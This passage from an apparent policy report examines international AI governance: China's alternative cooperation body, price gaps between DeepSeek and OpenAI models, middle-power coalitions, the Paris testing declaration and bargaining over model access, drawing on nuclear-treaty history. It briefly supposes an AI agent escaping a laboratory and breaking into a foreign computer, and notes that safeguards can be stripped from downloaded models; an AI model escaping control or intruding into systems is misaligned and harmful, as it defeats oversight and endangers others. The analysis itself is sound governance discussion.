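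China has also set up an alternative to the UN forums. García Herrero describes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which she says was founded on 29 July 2026, as an intergovernmental body centred on open-source models and the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. She suspects that China's talk of responsible governance is partly a way to win customers. Still, a government with few AI experts may value a capable model it can run itself more than a vote at the UN. It would replace its dependence on American companies with some dependence on Chinese ones, although Beijing could not switch off a model the government had already downloaded.

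García Herrero expects the world to divide into an American club for allies and a Chinese club for the Global South, with Washington and Beijing handling incidents between themselves. For countries outside both clubs, this division might be better than a joint US–China regime, because they could play one supplier off against the other. But it would be worse for safety, since a developer could avoid one club's rules by working in the other.

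### What Europe and the Global South want

European governments complain mainly about losing the best models or having no say over them. Many poorer countries have the more basic problem of affording advanced AI at all. In September, by García Herrero's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.14 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to its V4 Flash model, while OpenAI charged $5 for GPT-5.5. A health ministry sending a billion tokens a month would pay DeepSeek $140 or OpenAI $5,000. GPT-5.5 was more capable, but many tasks do not need the extra capability.

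The difference in price affects which rules each group can accept. Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop publishing the trained parameters of their strongest models. A European official worried about cyberattacks might welcome this, because nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. An official in a poorer country might see it as two rich suppliers closing off the cheap alternative. The Call responds to both concerns by asking for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, but it does not say what to do when these aims conflict.

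Neither group is united. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call, but India did not, and 19 of the EU's 27 members were not on the launch list. The United Arab Emirates also signed, but it is rich enough to buy large numbers of chips and has little in common with Kenya as a customer.

These differences would help the United States and China if they ever drafted an AI treaty. In the NPT, the United States and the Soviet Union met West German and Mexican demands with separate articles, and never faced a common list of demands. The United States could likewise promise its European allies more reliable access to its models, and China could offer African governments cheap models and training. Each group might then sign without gaining much influence over the treaty's central limits.

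### Whether a coalition without the leaders would bind anyone

One objection is that even a united coalition would contain almost none of the companies its rules were meant to control. García Herrero writes that "rules without leverage are not governance" and compares European regulation to a customs regime for other people's technology. If all twenty countries banned untested models, American and Chinese developers could keep training them, and an agent that escaped from a laboratory in California could still break into a computer in Australia.

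In the earlier example, a superpower lost 3 units by limiting itself and gained only 0.1 units from each small state that limited itself. It would gain only 2 units from the restraint of twenty small states, so their example would not persuade it to limit itself.

European regulators oversee a large market, and the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess them and report serious incidents. But a regulator's last resort is to ban a product. Since Europe has no equivalent model, a ban would have much the same effect on European users as the American order of June. Developers know this, so they can expect regulators to hesitate.

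A coalition could still have influence by writing standards that the leaders adopt later. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, began pressing for a ban on their spread in 1958. The United States resisted Ireland's resolution in 1960, but the General Assembly unanimously adopted a version the next year, and the superpowers later took up the same basic idea in the NPT. Ireland could not make them act on it before they had settled their dispute over West Germany.

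The most promising attempt to do this for AI came in Paris on 9 November. Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, all signatories of the Call, joined France, ten companies and several research and advocacy groups in a declaration. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they committed to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, with a shared public store of tests and results.

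Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the declaration, so the middle powers reached leading American developers without waiting for the American government. Neither Google nor any Chinese company signed at the launch. Developers have a practical reason to take part, because passing one accepted set of tests costs less than passing a different set in every country. Signing does not show that developers would accept a result that delayed a profitable release.

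China might also find standards from Paris or Oslo easier to accept than American ones. Hughes welcomed a Japanese draft of the Pacific pact in 1921 for a similar reason. The US–China incident channel still lacks a public definition of the incidents it covers. If middle powers spent a year reporting incidents to one another in a common format, negotiators in Washington and Beijing could borrow a definition that those countries had already used.

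The outsiders may not be the first to set standards, however. When the June controls ended, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for rating jailbreaks, and would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Bove reports that the company hoped this might become a template for global coordination. If American companies and officials agree on the tests first, other countries may end up adopting American standards.

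Outside powers could also trade their consent for access to American models. Given the June cut-off, a government could demand that the United States give advance notice of any withdrawal of a model, state its reason, allow an appeal and treat foreign users the same as American ones. Giving notice would constrain Washington little except in an emergency, but a promise never to withdraw a model would be far more restrictive, and no administration is likely to make one.

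The Dutch would be best placed to make such demands, because an agreement on chips would need their help to control sales of ASML's machines. If the two leaders wanted a veto over those sales, The Hague could ask for guaranteed access to American models in return. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could ask for something similar, and the four would be stronger if they bargained together. But refusing to export would hurt their own companies, ASML depends partly on American components, and the three in Asia rely on American military support against nearby threats. Washington would probably try to settle with each separately.

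The bargaining strength of these powers also depends on which AI models they could use if they refused to join an agreement. Better open-weight models make refusing easier, so governments that signed the Call have a reason to want such models to remain available. But anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy and run it without the oversight those governments are asking for.
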